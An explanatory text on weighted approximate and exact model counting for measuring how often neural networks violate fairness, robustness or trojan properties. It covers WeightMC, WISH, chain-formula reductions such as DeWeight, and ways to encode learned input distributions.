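Changing "Female" to "Male" raises the predicted income more often than it lowers it in the first two networks, while the reverse is true in the other two, although all four were trained on the same records. This difference may come from combinations of attributes that are rare or absent in the data, where training does little to determine a network's output. The effect of gender might be more consistent across the networks for real people, but the uniform count cannot show whether it is.

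Even with a realistic distribution, this test would include some impossible people, because changing a record can create them. For example, changing only the gender in a real husband's record produces a record of a female husband.

NPAQ's percentages and the fairness ratio also measure different properties. A decision tree that ignores sex would get a perfect score on NPAQ's gender test under any distribution, because changing sex cannot change its answer. Yet three such trees fail the ratio test under both Bayesian networks. Comparing NPAQ's results with FairSquare's therefore cannot show the effect of the distribution, because the property, the neural networks and the treatment of the inputs also differ. Isolating that effect would require repeating NPAQ's count on the same neural networks and property, with weights that reflect how common each combination of input values is.

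## How does weighted approximate counting work?

Repeating NPAQ's count with realistic weights would require weighted counting, which sums the weights of the violating inputs. Plain counting is the special case in which every input has the same weight, so weighted counting is at least as hard. For large formulas, programs can again compute only an (ε, δ) estimate.

### Literal weights and black-box weights

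There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible images of 100 binary pixels, too many to list a weight for each, so a program needs a rule for computing the weights. Literal weights need only one number per bit and have a simple structure that algorithms can exploit, but they treat the bits as independent.

A black-box weight function can express any dependence between variables. The program can pass it a complete assignment and get back a weight, but has no access to how the function computes it. For example, the function could give a very low weight to any census record that combines "Husband" with "Female".

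*Distribution-Aware Sampling and Weighted Model Counting for SAT* (Chakraborty, Meel and colleagues, 2014) presents WeightMC, an approximate counter that accepts any black-box function whose values are above 0 and at most 1. Because the function cannot return 0, the formula has to exclude impossible inputs.

### WeightMC step by step

WeightMC adapts ApproxMC, which uses random parity constraints to split the solutions into cells of roughly equal size. For a weighted count, the cells need roughly equal total weight instead. A single extremely heavy solution would make its cell outweigh all the others. WeightMC therefore divides each weight by the largest one, so that every scaled weight is at most 1, and requires the user to supply an upper bound r on the tilt.

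A single run works as follows:

1. A satisfiability solver finds solutions of the whole formula one at a time. After each solution, the program adds a clause that stops the solver from finding it again. If the solutions run out before their total scaled weight passes a threshold, the run returns their exact total weight.
2. Otherwise, the program adds a random parity constraint and lists the solutions in the remaining cell. If their scaled weight still passes the threshold, it tries again with two new constraints, then three, and so on.
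3. The run stops at the first cell whose scaled weight is above zero and no higher than the threshold. If the cell has i constraints, the estimate is its weight multiplied by 2ⁱ. (The published pseudocode multiplies by 2ⁱ⁻¹, but the proof uses 2ⁱ, which is the correct factor.)

The program performs t runs, discards any that found no suitable cell, and returns the median of the rest. The threshold depends on ε and the number of runs on δ:

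threshold = 2 × ⌈e^(3/2) × (1 + 1/ε)²⌉

t = ⌈35 × log₂(3/δ)⌉

The brackets mean rounding up. For ε = 0.8, (1 + 1/ε)² is 5.0625. Multiplying by e^(3/2) ≈ 4.48 gives 22.7, which rounds up to 23, and doubling that gives a threshold of 46. For δ = 0.2, log₂ 15 ≈ 3.91, and multiplying by 35 gives 136.7, so t is 137.

Suppose a network has 10,000 violating inputs. Half of them have a probability of 0.00003 each and the other half 0.00001, so the true probability of a violation is 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.2. The scaled weights are 1 and 1/3, and their sum over all the violating inputs is about 6,667. With seven parity constraints, the average cell has a scaled weight of 52, which is above the threshold. With eight, the average is 26, so most runs stop there. If the cell contains 18 of the more likely inputs and 20 of the others, its total probability is 0.00074, and the run returns 256 × 0.00074 ≈ 0.189.

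Scaling requires the largest weight, and finding the heaviest solution is itself a hard optimization problem. WeightMC avoids this problem by tracking the smallest weight found so far and multiplying it by r. No solution can weigh more than r times any other, so the result is at least as large as the true maximum.

### The guarantee and the cost of tilt

Chakraborty and colleagues prove that WeightMC's result is within a factor of 1 + ε of the true weighted count with probability at least 1 − δ. They also prove that its running time is polynomial in the size of the formula, 1/ε, log(1/δ) and r, given a satisfiability solver that answers each query in one step.

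The accuracy proof relies on the scaled weights being at most 1, which keeps the variance of a cell's scaled weight no larger than its average, as in plain counting. A run succeeds if it stops before adding too many constraints and the cell it stops at has a weight close to the average. Each of these has a probability of at least 1 − e^(−3/2), or about 0.78, so a run succeeds with probability at least 0.6. The median is wrong only if at least half of the runs fail, and the paper's bound on the probability of this is 3 × 0.98ᵗ, which is about 0.19 for 137 runs. This bound is very cautious, because even if every run failed with probability 0.4, the chance that at least 69 of 137 would fail is only about 1 percent.

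The running time grows with r because the program may need to list more solutions in each cell. It stops once the total weight of the listed solutions exceeds the threshold times r times the smallest weight seen. Each solution adds at least that smallest weight, so at ε = 0.8 the program needs at most 46r + 1 solver calls per cell. The limit is 47 calls if all weights are equal, 139 for a tilt bound of 3, and 46,001 for a bound of 1,000. Setting r below the true tilt would save time, but the largest scaled weight could then exceed 1 and the guarantee would no longer hold.

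### Experiments with nearly equal weights

Chakraborty and colleagues tested WeightMC on formulas from circuit verification, planning and probabilistic inference, with a tilt bound of 3, ε = 0.8 and δ = 0.2. They compared it with SDD, which computes the exact weighted count by compiling the formula into a diagram. Each program had 20 hours and 4 gigabytes of memory per formula. The table shows five of the 16 published results.

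| Formula | Variables | WeightMC (seconds) | SDD (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| or-70 | 140 | 771 | 0.83 |
| s953a_3_2 | 515 | 11,978 | 356 |
| ProcessBean | 4,768 | 53,746 | Out of memory |
| TreeMax | 24,859 | 34 | Out of time |
| LLReverse | 63,797 | 1,496 | Out of memory |

SDD was generally faster on small formulas but solved none of the nine with more than 1,000 variables. WeightMC solved all nine. The number of variables was a poor predictor of its running time. Where exact answers were available, every estimate was within the guaranteed range, and the overall relative error was 3.6 percent. In a separate test, its running time grew roughly in proportion to r, as the theory predicts.

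These experiments show that the method can handle large formulas, but they don't show that it can handle very unequal weights. SDD accepts only literal weights, so the experiments assigned them to randomly chosen variables, either 15 or 1 percent of the total, whichever was larger. A tilt bound of 3 spread over 15 variables gives each one a weight of about 0.518 for true and 0.482 for false. In the largest formula, about 638 variables shared the same tilt, so their weights were about 0.5004 and 0.4996.

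An unweighted count would have given nearly the same guarantee. If the heaviest solution weighs at most three times as much as the lightest, the number of solutions multiplied by the geometric mean of those two weights is within a factor of √3 ≈ 1.73 of the weighted count, and a tolerance of ε = 0.8 allows a factor of 1.8.

### Why the method fails on network formulas

Chakraborty and colleagues argue that a small tilt is reasonable in some applications, such as probabilistic models based on experts' rough estimates. A small tilt is not a reasonable assumption for the inputs of a neural network. If no allowed input is more than r times as likely as any other, the probability of a violation is within a factor of r of the violation fraction. The two can therefore differ by a large factor only if the distribution's weights are very unequal.

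The tilt in WeightMC depends only on the violating inputs, so it could be much smaller than the tilt over all allowed inputs. But an analyst rarely knows the violating inputs in advance, and usually has to derive a bound on the tilt from the weights alone.

*Taming Discrete Integration via the Boon of Dimensionality* (Dudek, Fried and Meel, 2020) considered WeightMC for NPAQ's formulas and rejected it for this reason. In one of the paper's settings, every input bit has a weight of 2/3 for 1 and 1/3 for 0. The heaviest input is all 1s, with weight (2/3)ⁿ, and the lightest is all 0s, with weight (1/3)ⁿ. Their ratio, 2ⁿ, is the only bound that the weights provide. NPAQ's census formulas have 66 input bits and its image formulas have 100, so the bound is at least 2⁶⁶, or about 7 × 10¹⁹. WeightMC's limit for a single cell would rise to about 3 × 10²¹ solver calls. A reviewer for NeurIPS (2020),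 the conference that published the paper, agreed that assuming a small tilt "is not realistic".

Real data gives much more uneven weights than 2/3 and 1/3. If each of 100 pixels is dark with probability 0.13, roughly the share of ink in an image of a handwritten digit, a blank image is more than 10⁸² times as likely as a completely dark one.

The structure of a query can sometimes give a lower bound on the tilt. NPAQ's largest robustness queries cover images that differ from a fixed image in exactly five pixels. With weights of 2/3 and 1/3, each flip doubles or halves an image's weight, so the altered images have between 1/32 and 32 times the weight of the original, and their tilt is at most 1,024 rather than 2¹⁰⁰. Even a tilt of 1,024 raises the limit for each cell to about 47,000 solver calls, a thousand times the limit for equal weights, and network formulas are slow to solve. The trojan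 queries have no such restriction, since 96 of their pixels can take any value.

### Splitting the solutions into weight bands

A single extremely unlikely violating input makes the tilt large, even though that input adds almost nothing to the total. Chakraborty and colleagues propose a variant, PartitionedWeightMC, that divides the solutions into bands by weight. The user supplies a lower bound L and an upper bound H on the weights. The first band contains the solutions with weights above H/2 and up to H, the second contains those with weights above H/4 and up to H/2, and so on down to L. The tilt within a band is at most 2, so WeightMC can process each band quickly. PartitionedWeightMC then adds up the results.

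There are N = ⌈log₂(H/L)⌉ + 1 bands. To keep the total risk of error at δ, the program allows each band a risk of δ/N. The result has the same guarantee as WeightMC's, but the running time now depends on the logarithm of the tilt bound.

When a 1 bit has weight 2/3 and a 0 bit has weight 1/3, changing a bit from 1 to 0 halves the input's weight. Each band therefore contains all the inputs with a given number of 1s, and they all have the same weight. For 66 input bits there are 67 bands, so the weighted count is the sum of 67 plain counts, each multiplied by a known weight. The stricter error limit raises the number of runs per band from 137 to 350, for a total of 23,450 runs. This is a lot of computation but feasible, unlike 10²¹ solver calls, and the bands can be counted in parallel.

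An analyst could also skip some bands. Under these weights, inputs with fewer than 24 ones have a total probability of less than 1 in 100,000, so skipping their 24 bands would lower the result by less than that. The method would then no longer guarantee relative accuracy, which matters if violations are very rare.

For any literal weights, taking logarithms turns the product of the weights into a sum, so restricting solutions to a band means limiting a weighted sum of bits. This is a pseudo-Boolean constraint, which requires a sum of bits with whole-number coefficients to reach a given value. The logarithms have to be rounded to whole numbers, which makes the tilt within a band slightly larger than 2. A solver for the partitioned variant has to handle these constraints together with the parity constraints. Chakraborty and colleagues wrote in 2014 that pseudo-Boolean solvers existed, but that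 none had the specialized handling of parity constraints that makes WeightMC practical.

Yang and Meel (2021) built such a solver, LinPB, in *Engineering an Efficient PB-XOR Solver*. It adds Gauss-Jordan elimination, a standard way of solving systems of linear equations, to an existing pseudo-Boolean solver. They tested it as part of an approximate counter on 1,076 formulas from binarized networks, with a limit of 5,000 seconds each. A simple version, which processed the parity constraints only after all the others, solved 804, compared with 802 for ApproxMC, which works on clauses. The simple version wasted time deriving consequences that an earlier check of the parity constraints would have made unnecessary. The final version solved 912, mainly because it turned useful consequences of the parity constraints into pseudo-Boolean constraints.

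It is still unclear whether this makes the partitioned variant practical for networks, because all of these counts were unweighted. A weight band adds another constraint that involves every weighted input bit, and the program has to solve dozens of bands. De Colnet and Meel developed the approach further in *Dual Hashing-based Algorithms for Discrete Integration* (2019), but Dudek and colleagues say it scales poorly, citing *Phase Transition Behavior of Cardinality and XOR Constraints* (2019) as evidence. Their assessment predates LinPB, so it is worth testing again.

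### Optimization instead of enumeration

*Taming the Curse of Dimensionality* (Ermon, Gomes and colleagues, 2013) introduced an earlier method, WISH, whose guarantee does not depend on the tilt. WISH searches for the heaviest solution in a cell instead of listing the cell's solutions.

This helps because, when all assignments are sorted from heaviest to lightest, the weights at positions 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on are enough to estimate the total weight within a factor of 2, however unequal the weights are. The program can divide the list into groups that end at those positions and treat every member of a group as if it had the weight of the lightest member. For example, if the weights are 8, 6, 5, 3, 2, 2, 1 and 1, the weights at those positions are 8, 6, 3 and 1. The groups have one, one, two and four members, so the estimate is 8 + 6 + 2 × 3 + 4 × 1 = 24, compared with a true total of 28.

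WISH uses parity constraints to approximate the weights at these positions. Each assignment satisfies i random constraints with probability 1/2ⁱ, so the heaviest assignment that satisfies all of them is typically near position 2ⁱ. WISH finds this assignment for many random sets of i constraints and takes the median of their weights. It does this for every i from 0 to n, the number of variables, and combines the medians as in the example.

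Ermon and colleagues prove that the result is within a factor of 16 of the true total with probability at least 1 − δ. If the true probability of a violation is 0.01, a result within that factor could be anywhere from about 0.0006 to 0.16. They also state that the method can reach any factor 1 + ε. For n input bits, the number of optimization problems grows in proportion to n × ln n × ln(1/δ), with a large constant. With the published parameters, 66 input bits and δ = 0.2 require 1,606 repetitions at each of 67 levels, or about 108,000 problems.

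Each of these problems is also harder than just finding a solution, and Ermon and colleagues note that the parity constraints can make them harder still. Chakraborty and colleagues point out that the original WISH experiments relied on time limits and relaxed versions of the optimization problems, which gave bounds with no guaranteed accuracy. When Dudek and colleagues ran WISH on the weighted network formulas, it solved none of them within eight hours.

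WISH's limited scalability has been attributed to a lack of optimization solvers that could handle parity constraints directly. Soos and Meel later built such a solver, GaussMaxHS, which they describe in *Gaussian Elimination meets Maximum Satisfiability*. They tested it on 9,628 problems that WISH had generated from models of magnetic materials and power grids. It solved 6,120 of them within 5,000 seconds each, compared with 5,473 for the solver it was based on, and was up to 100 times faster. But the examples they list have only 49 to 230 variables, whereas NPAQ's formulas have on the order of 100,000. A single weighted count also requires solving a series of these problems, including the hardest ones.

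## Can a weighted count be reduced to a plain count?

A weighted count can be turned into a plain count if every input bit has its own weight and each weight is a fraction. The method adds new bits to the formula so that more likely inputs appear in more solutions. A violating input that is nine times as likely as another appears in nine times as many solutions. A program then counts the solutions of the larger formula without weights and divides the result by a known constant.

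This reduction needs no bound on the tilt, a requirement that made WeightMC impractical for network formulas. It also lets weighted counting benefit from any improvement in plain counters. Meel (2017), in *Constrained Counting and Sampling*, points out that adapting a plain counter to handle weights requires understanding its code in detail and maintaining the adaptation as the code changes. *A Model Counter's Guide to Probabilistic Systems* (2019) also favours the reduction and mentions no clear performance benefit from building weights into the counting algorithm.

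### Chain formulas

The reduction needs a formula with exactly k solutions over m new bits. Meel uses a chain formula, a construction published with Chakraborty, Fried and Vardi in 2015. For an odd number k, the formula lists the new bits a₁, a₂, …, aₘ in order, matched to the m binary digits of k. Each bit except the last is followed by "or" if its digit is 1 and "and" if its digit is 0.

For k = 5 and m = 4, the binary form is 0101, which gives

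a₁ and (a₂ or (a₃ and a₄)).

The innermost part, "a₃ and a₄", has one solution. Putting "a₂ or" in front adds four more, because a₃ and a₄ can take any values when a₂ is 1. Putting "a₁ and" in front forces a₁ to be 1 and leaves the total at five. In general, "and" keeps the number of solutions the same, while "or" adds the place value of its binary digit, so the total is always k. If k is even, the chain stops at the last 1 in k's binary form, and the remaining bits can take either value.

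A chain formula also tests whether a number reaches a threshold. The four new bits form a binary number from 0 to 15, and the formula above is true for the five highest values, 11 to 15. If fair coin tosses set the bits, the formula is true with probability 5/16.

To give an input bit x the weight k/2ᵐ, the reduction adds the condition "x is 1 if and only if the chain formula is true". Then k of the 2ᵐ settings of the new bits are compatible with x = 1, and the other 2ᵐ − k with x = 0. Each input bit has its own new bits, so these numbers multiply across input bits, as literal weights do. The weighted count is the plain count divided by 2 to the power of the total number of new bits.

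Meel proves that a chain of m bits can be written with at most m clauses. Meel also shows that any reduction dividing by the same constant could save at most two variables per weighted bit, plus one overall. The main drawback is that the denominator of every weight must be a power of two, so a weight of 1/10 has to be rounded, for example to 1/8 with three new bits or 13/128 with seven.

### Two chains for one bit

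DeWeight, the tool that Dudek and colleagues built, can represent any fraction exactly. For a bit x with weight p/q, it replaces the "if and only if" condition with two conditions:

- If x is 1, a chain formula with p solutions must be true.
- If x is 0, a chain formula with q − p solutions must be true.

Only one of these conditions applies to any given input, so both chains can use the same new bits. Those bits need enough settings for the longer list of solutions, so their number is

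m = ⌈max(log₂ p, log₂(q − p))⌉.

A weight of 2/3 needs only one new bit, because the chains have two solutions and one solution.

Dudek and colleagues' main lemma states that if bit i has weight pᵢ/qᵢ, then

weighted count = (model count of the formula with the chains added) / (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ).

A violating input's weight is a product of fractions, with pᵢ/qᵢ for each bit that is 1 and (qᵢ − pᵢ)/qᵢ for each bit that is 0. The input appears in a number of solutions equal to the product of the numerators, because the chains for different bits share no variables. Dividing that number by the product of the denominators gives the input's weight. Inputs that do not violate the property appear in no solutions, so dividing the total number of solutions by the same product gives the weighted count.

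The constant is known exactly, so dividing an (ε, δ) estimate by it leaves the relative error unchanged. For network formulas, the sampling set has to include the new bits and the input bits, but not the helper variables. The number of solver calls grows only logarithmically with the number of variables, although each call may take longer.

Consider again the network that has two input bits and fails only when both are 1. If each bit is 1 with probability 1/10, then p = 1 and q − p = 9, so each input bit needs four new bits. The two chains are

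- for x = 1: a₁ and a₂ and a₃ and a₄, with one solution;
- for x = 0: a₁ or (a₂ and a₃ and a₄), with 8 + 1 = 9 solutions.

The constant is 10 × 10 = 100.

| Input | Solutions | Solutions divided by 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 9 × 9 = 81 | 0.81 |
| 01 | 9 × 1 = 9 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 1 × 9 = 9 | 0.09 |
| 11 (the violating set) | 1 × 1 = 1 | 0.01 |

The plain count of violations is 1, so the weighted count is 1/100, the correct probability for independent bits. If the network failed only on 00, the plain count would be 81 and the probability 0.81.

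### How rounding errors multiply

If the older method adds three new bits per input bit, the weight of 1/10 becomes 1/8. The calculated probability of a violation in the two-bit example is then 1/64, or about 0.016, instead of 0.01.

The error can be much larger for an image with 100 pixels. Rounding multiplies an image's weight by 0.125/0.1 = 1.25 for each pixel that is 1 and by 0.875/0.9 ≈ 0.97 for each pixel that is 0.

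| Pixels that are 1 | Rounded weight divided by true weight |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.74 |
| 30 | 112 |
| 100 | 4.9 billion |

The effect of rounding depends on which images are in the violating set. Images drawn with a weight of 1/10 have about ten pixels set to 1, and rounding changes the weight of such an image by about a quarter. If the violating set consists mostly of these images, the result may be usable. If it consists of images with 30 or more pixels set to 1, the result will be over a hundred times too high. An analyst usually does not know which case applies, so a guarantee has to allow for the worst one.

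Exact fractions can require more new bits than a counter can handle, so Dudek and colleagues also give an algorithm for rounding them. It finds the nearest fraction p/q for which both p and q − p fit the available bits. It starts with 0/1 and 1/1 and repeatedly adds the numerators and the denominators of two fractions to get one that lies between them. For a weight of 4/25, or 0.16, and a limit of three new bits, this produces 1/2, 1/3 and so on down to 1/7. The next fraction, 2/13, would need a chain with 11 solutions, but three bits have only eight settings, so the algorithm stops and returns 1/6, the closest fraction it has found.

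With three bits, the older method would round 4/25 to 1/8. Over 100 input bits, the weight of an input could then be wrong by a factor of up to about 50 billion, compared with about 59 if 4/25 is rounded to 1/6. A factor of 59 is still large, so enough bits are needed even with better rounding.

### Experiments on NPAQ's formulas

Dudek and colleagues tested DeWeight on 1,056 formulas from NPAQ: 960 on robustness, 60 on trojan attacks and 36 on fairness. They discarded 126 formulas that ApproxMC found to have no solutions, which left 930. Each run had one processor core, 4 gigabytes of memory and eight hours, with ε = 0.8 and δ = 0.2.

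DeWeight's developers compared it with Dyadic, their own implementation of the older reduction, in two experiments. In one, every input bit had a weight of 2/3. In the other, they drew each bit's weight at random from 0.1, 0.2, …, 0.9.

| | All weights 2/3 | Random one-decimal weights |
|---|---|---|
| New bits per input bit, DeWeight | 1 | 2.44 on average |
| New bits per input bit, Dyadic | 2 | 2.11 on average |
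| Formulas solved, DeWeight | 622 | 394 |
| Formulas solved, Dyadic | 489 | 108 |

DeWeight solved 67 percent of the 930 formulas with identical weights and 42 percent with random ones. Dyadic solved only one formula that DeWeight did not, and when it used three new bits per input bit for the weight of 2/3, it solved none. The number of new bits does not fully explain the difference, because Dyadic used fewer new bits in the random setting and still did much worse. Dudek and colleagues suspect that DeWeight's chains are easier for the counter, but they did not test this. Constructing the larger formula never took more than four seconds, and the counter spent over 99 percent of its time on satisfiability calls.

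Dyadic's answers also had very weak guarantees. With two new bits, it rounds 2/3 to 3/4, and Dudek and colleagues calculate that this adds an error term of at least 1.76 × 10⁸. This is the worst case for a census formula. Rounding reduces the weight of a 0 from 1/3 to 1/4, a factor of 4/3, so the total factor for an input of 66 zeros is (4/3)⁶⁶ ≈ 1.76 × 10⁸. For 100 pixels, the same calculation gives about 3 × 10¹².

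These are upper limits on the error, and the actual errors may have been much smaller. A typical census input under these weights has 44 ones and 22 zeros, and rounding changes its weight by a factor of only about 3. The experiment therefore shows that Dyadic could not guarantee a useful answer, but it does not show that Dyadic's answers were wrong by a factor of a hundred million.

The weights in both experiments were synthetic rather than fitted to the digit images or the census records. If a 1 stands for a dark pixel, a weight of 2/3 produces images with about 67 dark pixels out of 100. Real digits have about 13 and uniformly drawn images about 50, so this distribution is even less like digits than the uniform one. The random weights make some pixels more likely to be dark than others, but in a pattern unrelated to handwriting. The experiments measure how well the method handles unequal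 weights and do not provide better estimates of how often the networks fail on real inputs.

A reviewer of the paper by Dudek and colleagues asked why they had not drawn the weights from the whole range between 0 and 1, since such probabilities are often learned from data. Realistic weights could require many more new bits. If a pixel is dark with probability 0.13, its weight is 13/100, and the longer chain has 87 solutions, which requires seven new bits. An image with 100 such pixels would need 700 new bits, compared with 100 in the experiment with identical weights and about 244 with random weights. DeWeight already solved over a third fewer formulas with random weights than with identical ones.

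Dudek and colleagues acknowledge both limits, saying that DeWeight works well only for problems with about 100 input bits or fewer, and only if the weights need few bits, for example up to three decimal places. Weights with three decimal places can require ten new bits per input bit. The experiments used at most one decimal place, so they do not show that DeWeight can handle that many new bits.

The reviewer also complained that the setting "feels carefully chosen to exclude a priori any other competitor" except Dyadic. This seems partly fair, since all the formulas came from one application, and two other tools, WISH and the exact counter Ganak, solved none of them. But that application is the relevant one for judging whether weighted counting is possible on network formulas, and DeWeight solved hundreds of formulas that the other tools could not.

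### Exact counting and compilation

The reduction also works with exact counters. Meel combined the single-chain version with sharpSAT, an exact plain counter, and compared it with SDD, the exact weighted counter from the WeightMC experiments. The formulas came from areas such as probabilistic inference and circuit design, and Meel rounded the weights to fractions with denominators of at most 128. Within five hours, the reduction with sharpSAT solved 15 of the 16 cases in the main comparison, and SDD solved six. The reduction was faster on five of those six, and on one of them it took less than a second while SDD took almost three minutes.

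Some exact tools compile the formula into a circuit that makes counting easy. In one common type of circuit, the inputs of an "and" gate never share variables, and the inputs of an "or" gate are never true at the same time. A program can then compute a weighted count in one pass by multiplying at each "and" gate and adding at each "or" gate.

For example, take the neuron that outputs +1 when at least two of its three input bits are 1. A suitable circuit is

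(b₁ and (b₂ or (not b₂ and b₃))) or (not b₁ and b₂ and b₃).

If each bit has weight w, the weighted count is

w × (w + (1 − w) × w) + (1 − w) × w × w.

The expression equals 0.5 for w = 0.5 and 0.028 for w = 0.1. Changing the distribution changes only the numbers put into the expression.

Compilation is slow. Dudek and colleagues note that it takes most of the running time of DSharp, an exact compiler that can ignore helper variables. But compilation does not depend on the weights, so an analyst can compile a formula once and evaluate it under many distributions, such as one for each population in which a system might operate. DeWeight has to repeat the entire count for each distribution because its formula includes the weights.

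Exact results from a compiled circuit are also easier to compare, because they can reveal much smaller differences than estimates can. With ε = 0.8, each estimate can be wrong by a factor of up to 1.8, so two estimates must differ by a factor of more than 1.8 × 1.8 = 3.24 before the guarantee establishes which of two distributions gives the higher violation probability.

The difficulty is getting an exact answer at all. In *Model Counting in the Wild*, Shaw and Meel (2024) ran four counters, without weights, on 417 of NPAQ's formulas, with one hour and 16 gigabytes of memory for each.

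| Counter | Type | Formulas solved |
|---|---|---|
| ApproxMC | Approximate | 317 |
| GPMC | Exact | 249 |
| D4 | Exact | 165 |
| Ganak | Exact | 0 |

Together, the four counters solved 329 formulas. GPMC, an exact counter, was generally the fastest on the easiest 200 or so, while ApproxMC, which estimates the count, also solved harder ones. It therefore makes sense to try an exact counter for a few minutes before settling for an estimate.

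Exact counters tend to take longer on formulas whose variables are densely connected. Treewidth is a standard measure of this density, and it is low if the connections form something close to a tree. Shaw and Meel found that treewidth had a correlation of 0.38 to 0.48 with the running times of the five exact counters they tested, but almost none with ApproxMC's. The program they used to estimate treewidth timed out on the network formulas. Those formulas may well be densely connected, because each neuron in a fully connected layer depends on every neuron in the layer before it.

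The type of formula also affects which counter works best after the reduction. Shaw and Meel's collection includes 256 power-grid reliability formulas whose weights Kabir and Meel had removed in 2023 using chain formulas. The exact counter ExactMC solved 174 of these, and the approximate counter ApproxMC solved 145. Using an approximate counter with chain formulas, as DeWeight does, therefore suits neural network formulas but may not suit others.

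### Weighted and projected counters in 2025 and 2026

To compute a weighted count of violating inputs directly, a counter must support both weights and projected counting, the usual name for counting over a sampling set. Fichte and Hecher (2024) list 40 counters in *The Model Counting Competitions 2021–2023* and mark only c2d, D4 and GPMC as supporting both. All three are exact counters. The competition added a track for weighted projected counting in 2022.

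Approximate counters still solved the most unweighted network formulas in 2025. Yang and colleagues ran several counters on NPAQ's 960 robustness formulas, with a limit of 5,000 seconds and 4 gigabytes of memory each. ApproxMC solved 770, and their own counter, which works directly on neuron conditions, solved 868. Ganak solved 424, after solving none in Shaw and Meel's test. The two studies used different sets of formulas, different limits and perhaps different versions of Ganak, so better software may not explain all of the improvement.

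Another option is to count exactly without clauses. Pseudo-Boolean constraints can easily express a neuron's condition that at least k of n literals are true. *PBCounter* (Lai, Xu and Yin, 2023) presents a tool that computes exact weighted counts directly from such constraints, and it outperformed clause-based counters on three groups of problems. However, a similar exact tool, PBCount, solved none of the 960 robustness formulas in Yang and colleagues' comparison. *Towards Projected and Incremental Pseudo-Boolean Model Counting* (Yang and Meel, 2025) describes its successor, PBCount2, as the first exact pseudo-Boolean counter to support projection. PBCount2 might do better if the lack of projection was part of PBCount's problem.

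More computing power helps exact counters too. *gDMC* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) divides an exact count among many processor cores, and a core that runs out of work takes over part of another's. With 128 cores and a limit of 15 minutes per formula, it solved more competition formulas than any of three earlier distributed counters, the best of which solved 108. The median speedup kept rising with more cores. The tests were all plain counts, and none used network formulas.

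Recent theory also suggests that literal weights need not make counting harder. *Solving Restricted Versions of #SAT Faster than $2^m$* (2026) gives exact algorithms for two restricted types of formula, including those whose clauses have at most k literals, and extends them to weighted counting with the same time complexity. This fits the practical finding that plain counting is the main obstacle, though it does not make large network formulas easy to count.

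DeWeight could benefit from advances in counting since 2020 without any change to its reduction. Its published results used ApproxMC4. Yang and colleagues' counter accepts ordinary clauses alongside neuron conditions, so an analyst could add the chain formulas as clauses and leave the network in its compact form. The experiments with that counter were all unweighted, so they do not show how much of its advantage would remain with several hundred new bits in the sampling set.

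## How can a distribution learned from data be encoded?

The DeWeight experiments used synthetic weights. To estimate how often a network fails on real inputs, an analyst has to fit a distribution to data and encode it in a form that a counter accepts. Richer models can capture more of the dependence between bits, but they usually need more data and a larger formula.

The network that takes two bits and fails only on 11 is a convenient test case. Suppose the two bits of a real input always agree, and 10 percent of real inputs are 11. The true probability of a violation is then 0.1.

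### One frequency per bit

The simplest model records how often each bit is 1 in the data. Chain formulas can encode these frequencies directly as literal weights. The estimates need little data. With 5,000 images, an estimated frequency of 0.13 has a standard error of about half a percentage point.

However, the model leaves out correlation, so it gives a violation in the two-bit example a probability of 0.01, a tenth of the true value.

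One-hot codes cause a further problem, because literal weights also give weight to strings that the formula excludes. Suppose a feature has three categories with frequencies of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and an analyst uses these as the weights of its three bits. The string for the first category has a weight of 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.648, and the other two valid strings have 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.018 each. The three weights add up to only 0.684. Dividing by this total raises the first category's share to about 95 percent and cuts each of the others to under 3 percent. The analyst can restore the original shares by replacing each frequency f with the weight f/(1 + f), here 4/9, 1/11 and 1/11, before dividing by the new total.

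*A Model Counter's Guide to Probabilistic Systems* describes dividing by the total weight of the allowed inputs, which requires a second count. If a program estimates both counts, their errors can multiply. For one-hot codes, the analyst can calculate the second count by hand.

### A mixture with a hidden selector

A mixture model has several components, each with its own frequency for every bit, and a hidden selector that picks one component at random for each input. The bits are independent within a component but not overall. In the two-bit example, one component could always produce 00 and the other always 11, selected with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, respectively. This reproduces the true distribution, so the computed probability of a violation is 0.1.

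For handwriting, the components might correspond to different digits and writing styles. The data have no style labels, so a fitting program has to infer the styles. The standard method, expectation-maximization, alternates between estimating which component produced each image and updating the components' frequencies.

An analyst can handle a mixture one component at a time, without a new kind of encoding. A tool such as DeWeight can compute the probability of a violation under each component, and the analyst can average the results, weighting them by the selector's probabilities. If every result is within a factor of 1 + ε of the true value, so is the average. This requires one weighted count per component, each with a smaller δ than the overall one. With ten components and an overall δ of 0.2, each count needs a δ of 0.02.

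A single formula can also include the selector as extra variables. These variables belong in the sampling set because several components may produce the same input, and each adds to that input's probability.

Pixels near the edge of a stroke are dark in some training images and light in others. Within a component, the model sets these pixels independently, so the images it generates have ragged strokes. More components would reduce the problem, but each would have fewer images to learn from.

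### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network has a table for each variable. The table gives the variable's distribution for every combination of values of its parents, which are the variables it directly depends on. The probability of an input is the product of one entry from each table. In the two-bit example, the first bit is 1 with probability 0.1. The second bit's table has two rows, one for each value of the first bit. The second bit is 1 with probability 1 if the first bit is 1, and with probability 0 otherwise. The input 11 therefore has probability 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, and 01 has probability 0.9 × 0 = 0.

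Chavira and Darwiche developed an encoding that adds a variable to the formula for each table entry. The variable is true exactly when the input matches that entry. Its weight is the entry's probability if it is true and 1 if it is false. The variables that describe the input always have weight 1. As *Exploiting Structure in Weighted Model Counting Approaches to Probabilistic Inference* (2014) explains, multiplying all these weights gives the probability of the input.

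*Three Modern Roles for Logic in AI* (2020) works through a Bayesian network with three binary variables and ten table entries. The probability of any Boolean expression is the weighted count of the formula that joins the encoded network and the expression with "and". An analyst can get the probability of a violation by using the formula for the violation as the expression.

DeWeight requires the weights of a variable and its negation to add up to 1, but in this encoding they add up to 1 + θ, where θ is the table entry. Dividing both weights by 1 + θ meets the requirement, and multiplying the final result by 1 + θ corrects for the division. For an entry of 0.1, the weights become 1/11 and 10/11.

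The tables can become very large. The table for a binary variable with ten binary parents has 1,024 rows, so the 48,842 Adult records would average only about 48 per row. The number of weighted variables depends on both the number of table entries and the number of input bits. *Exploiting Structure in Weighted Model Counting Approaches to Probabilistic Inference* describes an alternative encoding by Sang, Beame and Kautz that uses fewer variables and clauses, although its clauses can be longer for variables with many values.

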